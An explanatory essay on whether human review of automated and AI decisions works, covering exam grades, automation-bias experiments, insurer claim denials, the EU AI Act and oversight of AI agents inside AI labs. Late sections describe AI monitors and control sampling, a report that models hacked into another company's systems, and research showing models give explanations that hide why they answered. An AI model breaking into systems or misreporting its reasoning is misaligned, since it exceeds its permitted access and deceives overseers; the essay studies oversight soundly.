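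Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates when a school had about five pupils or fewer in a subject, and gave the estimates some weight for groups of up to about fifteen. This was statistically reasonable, but private schools have more small classes, so their grades relied more on teachers' estimates. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the state schools that most pupils attend.

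### Why the exam grades fell in four days

On 13 August 2020, pupils received A-level grades calculated by a model. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and several prepared legal challenges. They could not appeal against their ranking or the model. Yet on 17 August, before any court had ruled or anyone had proved a grade wrong, Ofqual and the government gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade.

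The calculation had harmed many people on the same morning. They were easy to organise, because they already knew one another from school and their teachers and parents took their side. The Post Office's helpline, by contrast, had told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Members of Parliament from the governing party heard from angry families in their own constituencies. The number of people affected does not by itself explain the speed of the reversal, since Robodebt also affected hundreds of thousands of people and lasted for years after the first public outcry.

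Pupils could also compare the calculated grade with a teacher's estimate, whereas a refused borrower never learns what a credit manager would have decided. A gap between the two grades looked like an error, though it did not prove one. About 38 per cent of A-level grades in England were A or A* under the teachers' estimates, compared with about 28 per cent under the model and about 25 per cent in 2019. Overall, the model's grades were probably closer to what exams would have produced. The model lost its authority because people would not accept that a pupil's grade should depend on her school's history, even if the totals matched.

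The government could replace the calculated grades with teachers' estimates in an afternoon, without lowering anyone's grade. Universities had to find room for more students, but the government did not have to repay any money, whereas the Australian government did when Robodebt ended. Ministers also had little time to defend the model, because universities were confirming places that week. Scotland had already abandoned its own calculated grades two days before the English results came out.

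The model's novelty probably also counted against it. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest that people become reluctant to question a system once it is part of daily life. Credit scores had been in routine use for years before most Americans heard of them, but English pupils first encountered the exam model on the day they received its disappointing results.

It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most, because they all applied at once. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma taken at schools around the world, offers a partial comparison. It also cancelled its exams, and in early July it published grades calculated using schools' past results. Pupils protested immediately, but their families lived in many countries and had no single government to press. The organisation adjusted its grades in the pupils' favour six weeks later, on the same day England gave up its model.

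## Does a human reviewer restore human judgement?

England dropped its exam model, but organisations more often keep a system and appoint someone to check its results. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong and can act on the error. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether people notice such errors. They used flight simulators because airlines had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error.

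### Automation bias in the simulator

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a very simple flight simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the method and results in more detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes and said that the gauges and map were always accurate.

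The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. The last figure for wrong instructions is calculated from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
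| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the system. Students with the aid did this 65 per cent of the time, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid.

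They still did better overall with the aid, because it was usually right. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, its benefits and harms balance when

13 × (1 − *f*) = 52 × *f*

This gives *f* = 0.2. If the aid had failed on more than one event in five, the students would have done worse with it than without it, assuming they trusted it just as much.

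The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It announced 94 per cent of events, but their average estimate was 81 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer who honestly reports that she checked the evidence may therefore be mistaken.

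Skitka's team then tried some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, though this person also had multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students they must check each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. These results suggest that a written warning, like the one Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores, probably does little by itself.

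Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions do not reliably solve it. They explained it mainly by attention, since a person with several things to do stops looking at whatever the machine usually gets right. This fits the simulator, where the joystick needed constant attention.

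### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Other experiments found people rejecting good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants chose whether a bonus for accuracy would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion* and found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In a later study, people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

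Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured its influence as

weight of advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

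On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice they were told came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way toward advice they were told came from other people. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds and received advice of 160 would move to 171 in the first case and 174 in the second.

The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's were much more willing to choose the model if they had not watched it perform. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and to lose it when they see one make a mistake or have to choose between it and their own judgement.

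The kind of task matters too. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as whether an engine is on fire, where there is a fact to find, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts of what people will do, where any method will often be wrong. Pilots are also busy and may never learn of an error, whereas people in the forecasting experiments had little else to do and the researchers showed them the errors. A reviewer could therefore miss a system's hidden mistakes and overreact to its visible ones. Staff at the Ann Arbor hospital may have overreacted in this way when they dropped an accurate formula over its "obvious errors".

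### Advice from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for its advice, which can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often such models were right, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without being more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, probably because they then had something to check.

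Doctors trained to check AI advice can still be misled by it. In a trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who got sound advice. The trial was small, and because it had no untrained group, it does not show how much the course helped.

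People can also fail to benefit from correct answers. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the study shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people will do with it.

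### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, allowed a rare test of reviewers doing their real jobs. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score used official records to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. Reports with the highest scores for removal were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

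The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, often entering zero where the records showed a different value. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score each worker saw with the one the model should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county adopted the tool, excluding those the law required it to investigate.

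The workers used the scores. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the scores were introduced, but afterwards their choices matched the scores more closely. However, they investigated only 66 per cent of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Call workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of reports whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with a wrongly low score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that the call workers had recognised real risks.

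The result is less reassuring for families whose scores were too high. Workers investigated most of the people wrongly labelled "mandatory", and below the top scores they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. Many of the errors were small, and the study measured them against the score the model should have calculated, which could itself be wrong about a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did as well as they did, but they suggest some reasons. The workers had heard the call, and they had the time and access to look up the correct facts in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff trained with the score might not do as well, a concern that the studies of doctors' lost skills also raise.

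### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had much less opportunity to exercise judgement. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which the company accepts it. Claims that do not match go to a company doctor for denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

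Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 74 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

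Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the system never stopped anyone's treatment. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. The documents do not show how many denials were wrong, and some of the tests may well have been unnecessary.

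Cigna had arranged the work so that these doctors had no evidence in front of them other than the system's advice, which makes automation bias a poor explanation for what they did. A former executive who developed PXDX said that rejecting a small claim had once cost more than paying it, because a nurse and a doctor had to look at it. The system removed that expense. According to the former employees, doctors still signed the rejections, but without doing the review that the signature was supposed to certify.

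Patients then had to find the errors. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. On that estimate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without further review.

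### Oversight on paper

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could catch the system's errors.

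Green argues that human reviewers mostly cannot restore human judgement. He cites police officers in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also thinks that people who override algorithms usually make the decision worse. The evidence for this second claim is weaker than he suggests, because some of it concerns judges who departed from risk scores, which Virginia's judges did partly out of mercy towards the young. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers corrected many errors, but treats them as an exception.

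Green also argues that, however well reviewers perform, a promise of human oversight can persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped to decide what support job seekers got. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion". Green finds the same problem in the *Loomis* judgment, which let a judge consider a COMPAS score partly because it had not changed the sentence. But courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if scores do change sentences, the court's worries about their accuracy still apply.

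Green therefore wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the decision suits an algorithm. He would rule out some uses entirely and bar unreliable algorithms from decisions that need a lot of discretion. If staff would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show that it improves their decisions, through experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

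This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, and that organisation has the money and data to meet it. But Green's default is to leave decisions with people, who would not have to pass the same test. The credit manager who turned applicants away on a hunch never had to show that his hunches were sound. Green replies that an agency which rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways, though his proposal would not require it to.

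### Who takes the blame

Appointing a reviewer also gives an organisation someone to blame. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the blame for an accident even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

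Elish's main aviation case is Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and the crew did not work out what was wrong in time. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that they made mistakes, but points out that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then suddenly returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

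The expectation that people will supervise automated machines is much older than modern airliners. In a paper with Tim Hwang, Elish discusses *Brouse v. United States* (1949), which followed a collision between a small plane and an army plane on autopilot. The court held that the army crew still had a duty to keep a lookout. That was reasonable because the crew could see out of the window, but such a duty is harder to defend when the operator cannot see what the machine is doing.

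Green describes a similar case in policing. Detroit officers arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The companies that supplied the technology also blamed the investigators. The detective should have looked for other evidence, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

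### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for credit scoring, public benefits, education, policing and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

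These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in another part of its "digital omnibus" package, which took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

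Article 14 requires more than a signature, and PXDX as ProPublica described it would hardly have met its standard. Having two people confirm a result separately is also a better safeguard than having them share a screen, which did not help Skitka's students. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since Skitka's training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The article also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and Green wants that evidence before a system is used.

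### When review works

Reviewers need time for each case. Cigna's doctors had about a second, and the students in the simulator had to watch their gauges while steering. An organisation can check beforehand whether its staff have time for review by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes each one needs and comparing the total with the hours available. If it bought the system to save those hours, staff are unlikely to have enough time.

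Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system. The Allegheny workers had the telephone call and the original records. The students had accurate gauges and still made mistakes, so the information has to be something the reviewer will actually look at. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its recommendation. Recording the decision first also gives the organisation a record of when the system changed somebody's mind.

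Reviewers need to have the authority to depart from the system in practice. In Allegheny, a third of the "mandatory" reports were not investigated, so supervisors must have agreed to exceptions fairly often. Accountability may also help, but it is difficult to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

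Finally, reviewers have to find out when they were wrong. Regular feedback may explain why the doctors' diagnoses improved in the Leeds trial. If reviewers see only the system's errors, they may come to distrust it too much, so they need to see their own as well. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which could also have listed the denials later overturned on appeal. Where errors rarely come to light, an organisation can plant test cases. Airports, for example, add images of fake weapons to baggage X-rays and record how many the screeners find.

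## What do these cases imply for overseeing today's AI?

Cigna's doctors had about a second for each claim because the company had set up their work that way. When AI produces work faster than people can read it, reviewers can also run short of time without anyone planning it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

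The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 a month in early 2025. There were also more developers by then, so total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The table converts the study's percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

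| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes with no human review was nine times as high. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

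The engineers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were as likely as the rest to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. But reviewers had twice as much to do, and the company eventually let software approve some changes. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, so we cannot tell from the table how many reviewers deferred.

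It is unclear whether the code got worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company judged its success by the number of pull requests, which would not have revealed the change in who was reviewing the code.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is under similar pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review has become the constraint. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, then

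speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose writing code takes 60 per cent of the time and reviewing it takes 40 per cent. Writing eight times faster makes the whole job only 2.1 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times faster. Any further gain has to come from spending less time on review, so managers have more reason to cut review time as the AI improves.

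### AI that measures its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

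Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal messages and documents. The ratings may be right, but an outsider would need the same records to check them. Lenders once faced a similar problem, when much of the research on whether scorecards worked came from Fair, Isaac.

Asking employees is not clearly better. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions (METR, 2026). By November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving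 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things and can both be right, but a company that chooses which one to publish has a good deal of influence over how fast the public thinks AI is advancing.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its AI. In August, about 30,000 *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before it happened. In the month's billion decisions, it blocked about 21,000 actions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

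People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software decides which one. Reading them all would take more than 200 full-time staff at five minutes each, so some selection is unavoidable. But the 50 that people see are a poor guide to what the software missed. A company can check that by having people read some of the other transcripts, chosen at random. If they read *n* of them and find no serious problem, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below

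3 ÷ *n*

A clean sample of 300 transcripts would give a limit of 1 in 100, which still allows about 1,000 missed problems a week. Reducing that to 100 would take a clean sample of 3,000, or about 250 hours of reading. The calculation also assumes that the readers would recognise a problem when they saw one, which the pilots in the simulator often failed to do.

### Language models in official decisions

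Public bodies have already relied on language models in decisions, in some cases without their leaders knowing. In late 2025 the authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, after West Midlands Police advised that they were a risk. The police evidence cited an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from an internet search, but corrected this in January 2026, telling them that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had produced it. He retired within days. The invented match may not have changed the decision, because an official inspection found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured.

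ProPublica reported in June 2025 on a tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had built to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool used a language model to classify whether the department could do without each contract, based on roughly the first 10,000 characters of its text. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, but could not show how much the tool had influenced the decisions. The department said that its staff had reviewed them. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool, said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended.

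In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, a similar tool, in the other. Lawyers in the two cases were able to find the mistakes because courts publish their reasons and anyone can look up a quotation. A company that lost a veterans' contract had no comparable document to check.

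People discovered these cases because the errors were obvious once someone looked. If a model misjudged which contract matters but stated no false facts, the mistake would be much harder to find.

### How language models differ from scorecards

A language model gives an official an argument, rather than the number a clerk got from a scorecard. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm while good writing took effort. AI can now produce such prose easily, so he wants reviewers mostly to ignore the writing. Officials have the same difficulty judging the thought behind a well-written recommendation. But reasons can also weaken deference by giving readers something to check, as the judges' invented quotations did.

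However, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that rarely mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do this less often. But an official who found no fault in such an explanation would still not know why the model made its recommendation.

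A credit scorecard had one purpose, and a lender had to keep rechecking it for it to qualify under Regulation B. People can use a general language model for advice on football supporters one day and on contracts the next, without anyone having tested it for either. Often nobody has formally decided to adopt it. The company that supplies the model also gains influence over decisions that no public body authorised it to make. Stone and Mittelstadt raise this concern about GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about British government services. But people who use one model for many tasks will see it fail at some of them, and may become more cautious about the rest.

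Lenders and the makers of COMPAS knew how their systems assigned points, though they kept this secret. A language model has no table of points to publish. Its answer can change with the wording of the question, so an official who dislikes an answer can reword the question until she gets one she prefers, much as some probation officers adjusted their entries to the scoring program. Critics can also use this sensitivity to test a model, by submitting a case twice with only a name or an address changed and comparing the results. They need access to the model but don't need to understand how it works inside.

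The largest difference may be that AI can now act. A wrong credit score did no harm until a lender used it, but an agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone has reviewed the decision, and a right to override is little use once the damage has happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Unlike a credit manager acting on a hunch, agents usually leave a detailed record of what they did. But Horizon also recorded every keystroke, and this did not help the subpostmasters, who could not see the records.

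### Lessons from older institutions

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, and argue that it is misleading to think of them as intelligent agents. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and an official category summarises people's circumstances. A large model similarly summarises a huge quantity of human writing. Such summaries let people use knowledge they could never have gathered themselves, but summarising loses detail and gives power to whoever controls the summaries. Societies responded to the earlier technologies by creating institutions such as regulators and professional editors, and Farrell and colleagues expect large models to need new ones too.

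The benefit cases fit this account well, since a yearly income figure was a useful summary until an agency treated it as a record of what people earned each fortnight. The comparison is less convincing for AI agents, which can take actions such as breaking into a company's computers. Rules designed for summaries, such as prices, may not be enough for systems that act.

Dan Davies, an economist and former bank analyst, explains why organisations fail to notice the harm they do. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) he describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a decision follows from a rule and the people it affects can reach only staff who have no power to change it. An airline passenger who has lost her seat can shout at the gate agent, but the agent did not write the policy, and the person who did never hears the complaint. Davies draws on the management theorist Stafford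 Beer, who thought organisations needed a channel to carry urgent bad news past the usual summaries to someone who can act.

The Horizon helpline was a sink of this kind, because it treated each of hundreds of complaints as if it were the only one. A language model could make this worse by answering complaints politely, at almost no cost, without passing any of them on. But it could also be used to search across all the complaints and detect that hundreds of people were reporting the same fault. Davies's theory explains ignorance better than concealment, though, and Simon Clarke's warning did reach people at the Post Office who could have acted on it.

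In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without any sudden takeover, and people would have less power to correct them. Competition would make this hard to stop, since a firm or state that kept slower human staff might lose to one that replaced them.

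Some of the earlier cases support part of this argument. The Dutch state needed people's answers for its census, whereas Robodebt could take its figures from the tax office, so claimants had no cooperation to withhold. But judges and journalists also helped to end automated systems, and their influence did not depend on anyone's labour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that he doubted such a drift would happen if developers could cheaply make each system do what its users intended, because people could then use AI to look after their own interests. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. His condition is demanding, since an AI that did what the Department of Human Services intended in 2016 would have sent out the debt notices.

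### Four tests for an oversight scheme

An oversight scheme should first settle who has to prove an error. Dana had to produce old payslips, and Seema Misra had to find a fault in software she could not examine. It would be better if the organisation had to show that its system worked for cases like theirs, and the person affected only had to raise a reasonable doubt. Green's proposal would put this burden on the organisation, but article 14 of the EU's AI Act would not.

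The second test is whether staff can override the system without penalty, and whether the organisation records their overrides. American bank examiners paid particular attention to overrides, which made it safer to follow the score. A fairer scheme would also examine a random sample of decisions in which staff agreed with the system.

Outsiders also need to see the log of known faults. Otherwise they depend on the organisation to admit that its system makes mistakes, which the Post Office would not do.

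Finally, somebody should still be able to do the work without the system. England could abandon its exam model in an afternoon because it had the teachers' estimates to use instead. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot abandon its software that quickly, even if someone proves it wrong, because nobody is left to do the work.

Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators partly meets these tests. Anthropic intends to place independent assessors from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as its index. The nearest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff.

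That access made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version estimated a speedup of just under two times and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question had been low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to question the company's position.

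The public still could not check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the important gaps. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other companies move faster and so increase the risk. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but Anthropic was judging its own claim to it. European law handles trade secrets in credit scoring better, since a regulator or court sees the information and decides how much to release.

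Evaluators also need to be able to criticise a company without losing their access. The Post Office dismissed Second Sight after it became critical. Anthropic's record is better so far. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it gave METR extensive access again after the critical review in May. But such access depends on the company's goodwill. Evaluators can publish a disagreement, but the company still decides whether its model has crossed its own threshold. The plan also doesn't protect the ability to work without AI. Anthropic could address this by having staff do a sample of research tasks unaided and recording how well they do.

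Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers. A developer cannot withdraw this legal duty after a bad report, as it could an invitation to auditors. But a legal duty does not guarantee a good audit: the Australian Ombudsman had legal powers and still cleared Robodebt in 2017, because officials misled his office. Auditors therefore need to examine the original records and fault logs themselves, and a developer should face a penalty for misleading them. Audits of developers also do little for someone in Dana's position, whose complaint is about how an agency used a program.

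The voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could satisfy the third test if it published its findings. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that breaks its promise need not prove anything to anyone. Critics can quote the promise, which might have some effect, but the accord gives them no equivalent of the hearings and lawsuits that opponents of the Army Corps of Engineers could use to hold the Corps to its claims.

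### Are the cases a fair guide?

Scandals leave more records than systems that work without incident, so estimating how often AI will fail from Horizon and Robodebt would exaggerate the danger. The tests depend less on the failure rate, because they concern what happens to a person after an error. They also draw on systems that caused no scandal, such as credit scoring and breast screening. The failure rate does affect how much oversight is worth paying for. Requiring proof and a fault log would be a waste for software that suggests spelling corrections, but worth the cost for a system that can stop someone's income, even if it is seldom wrong.

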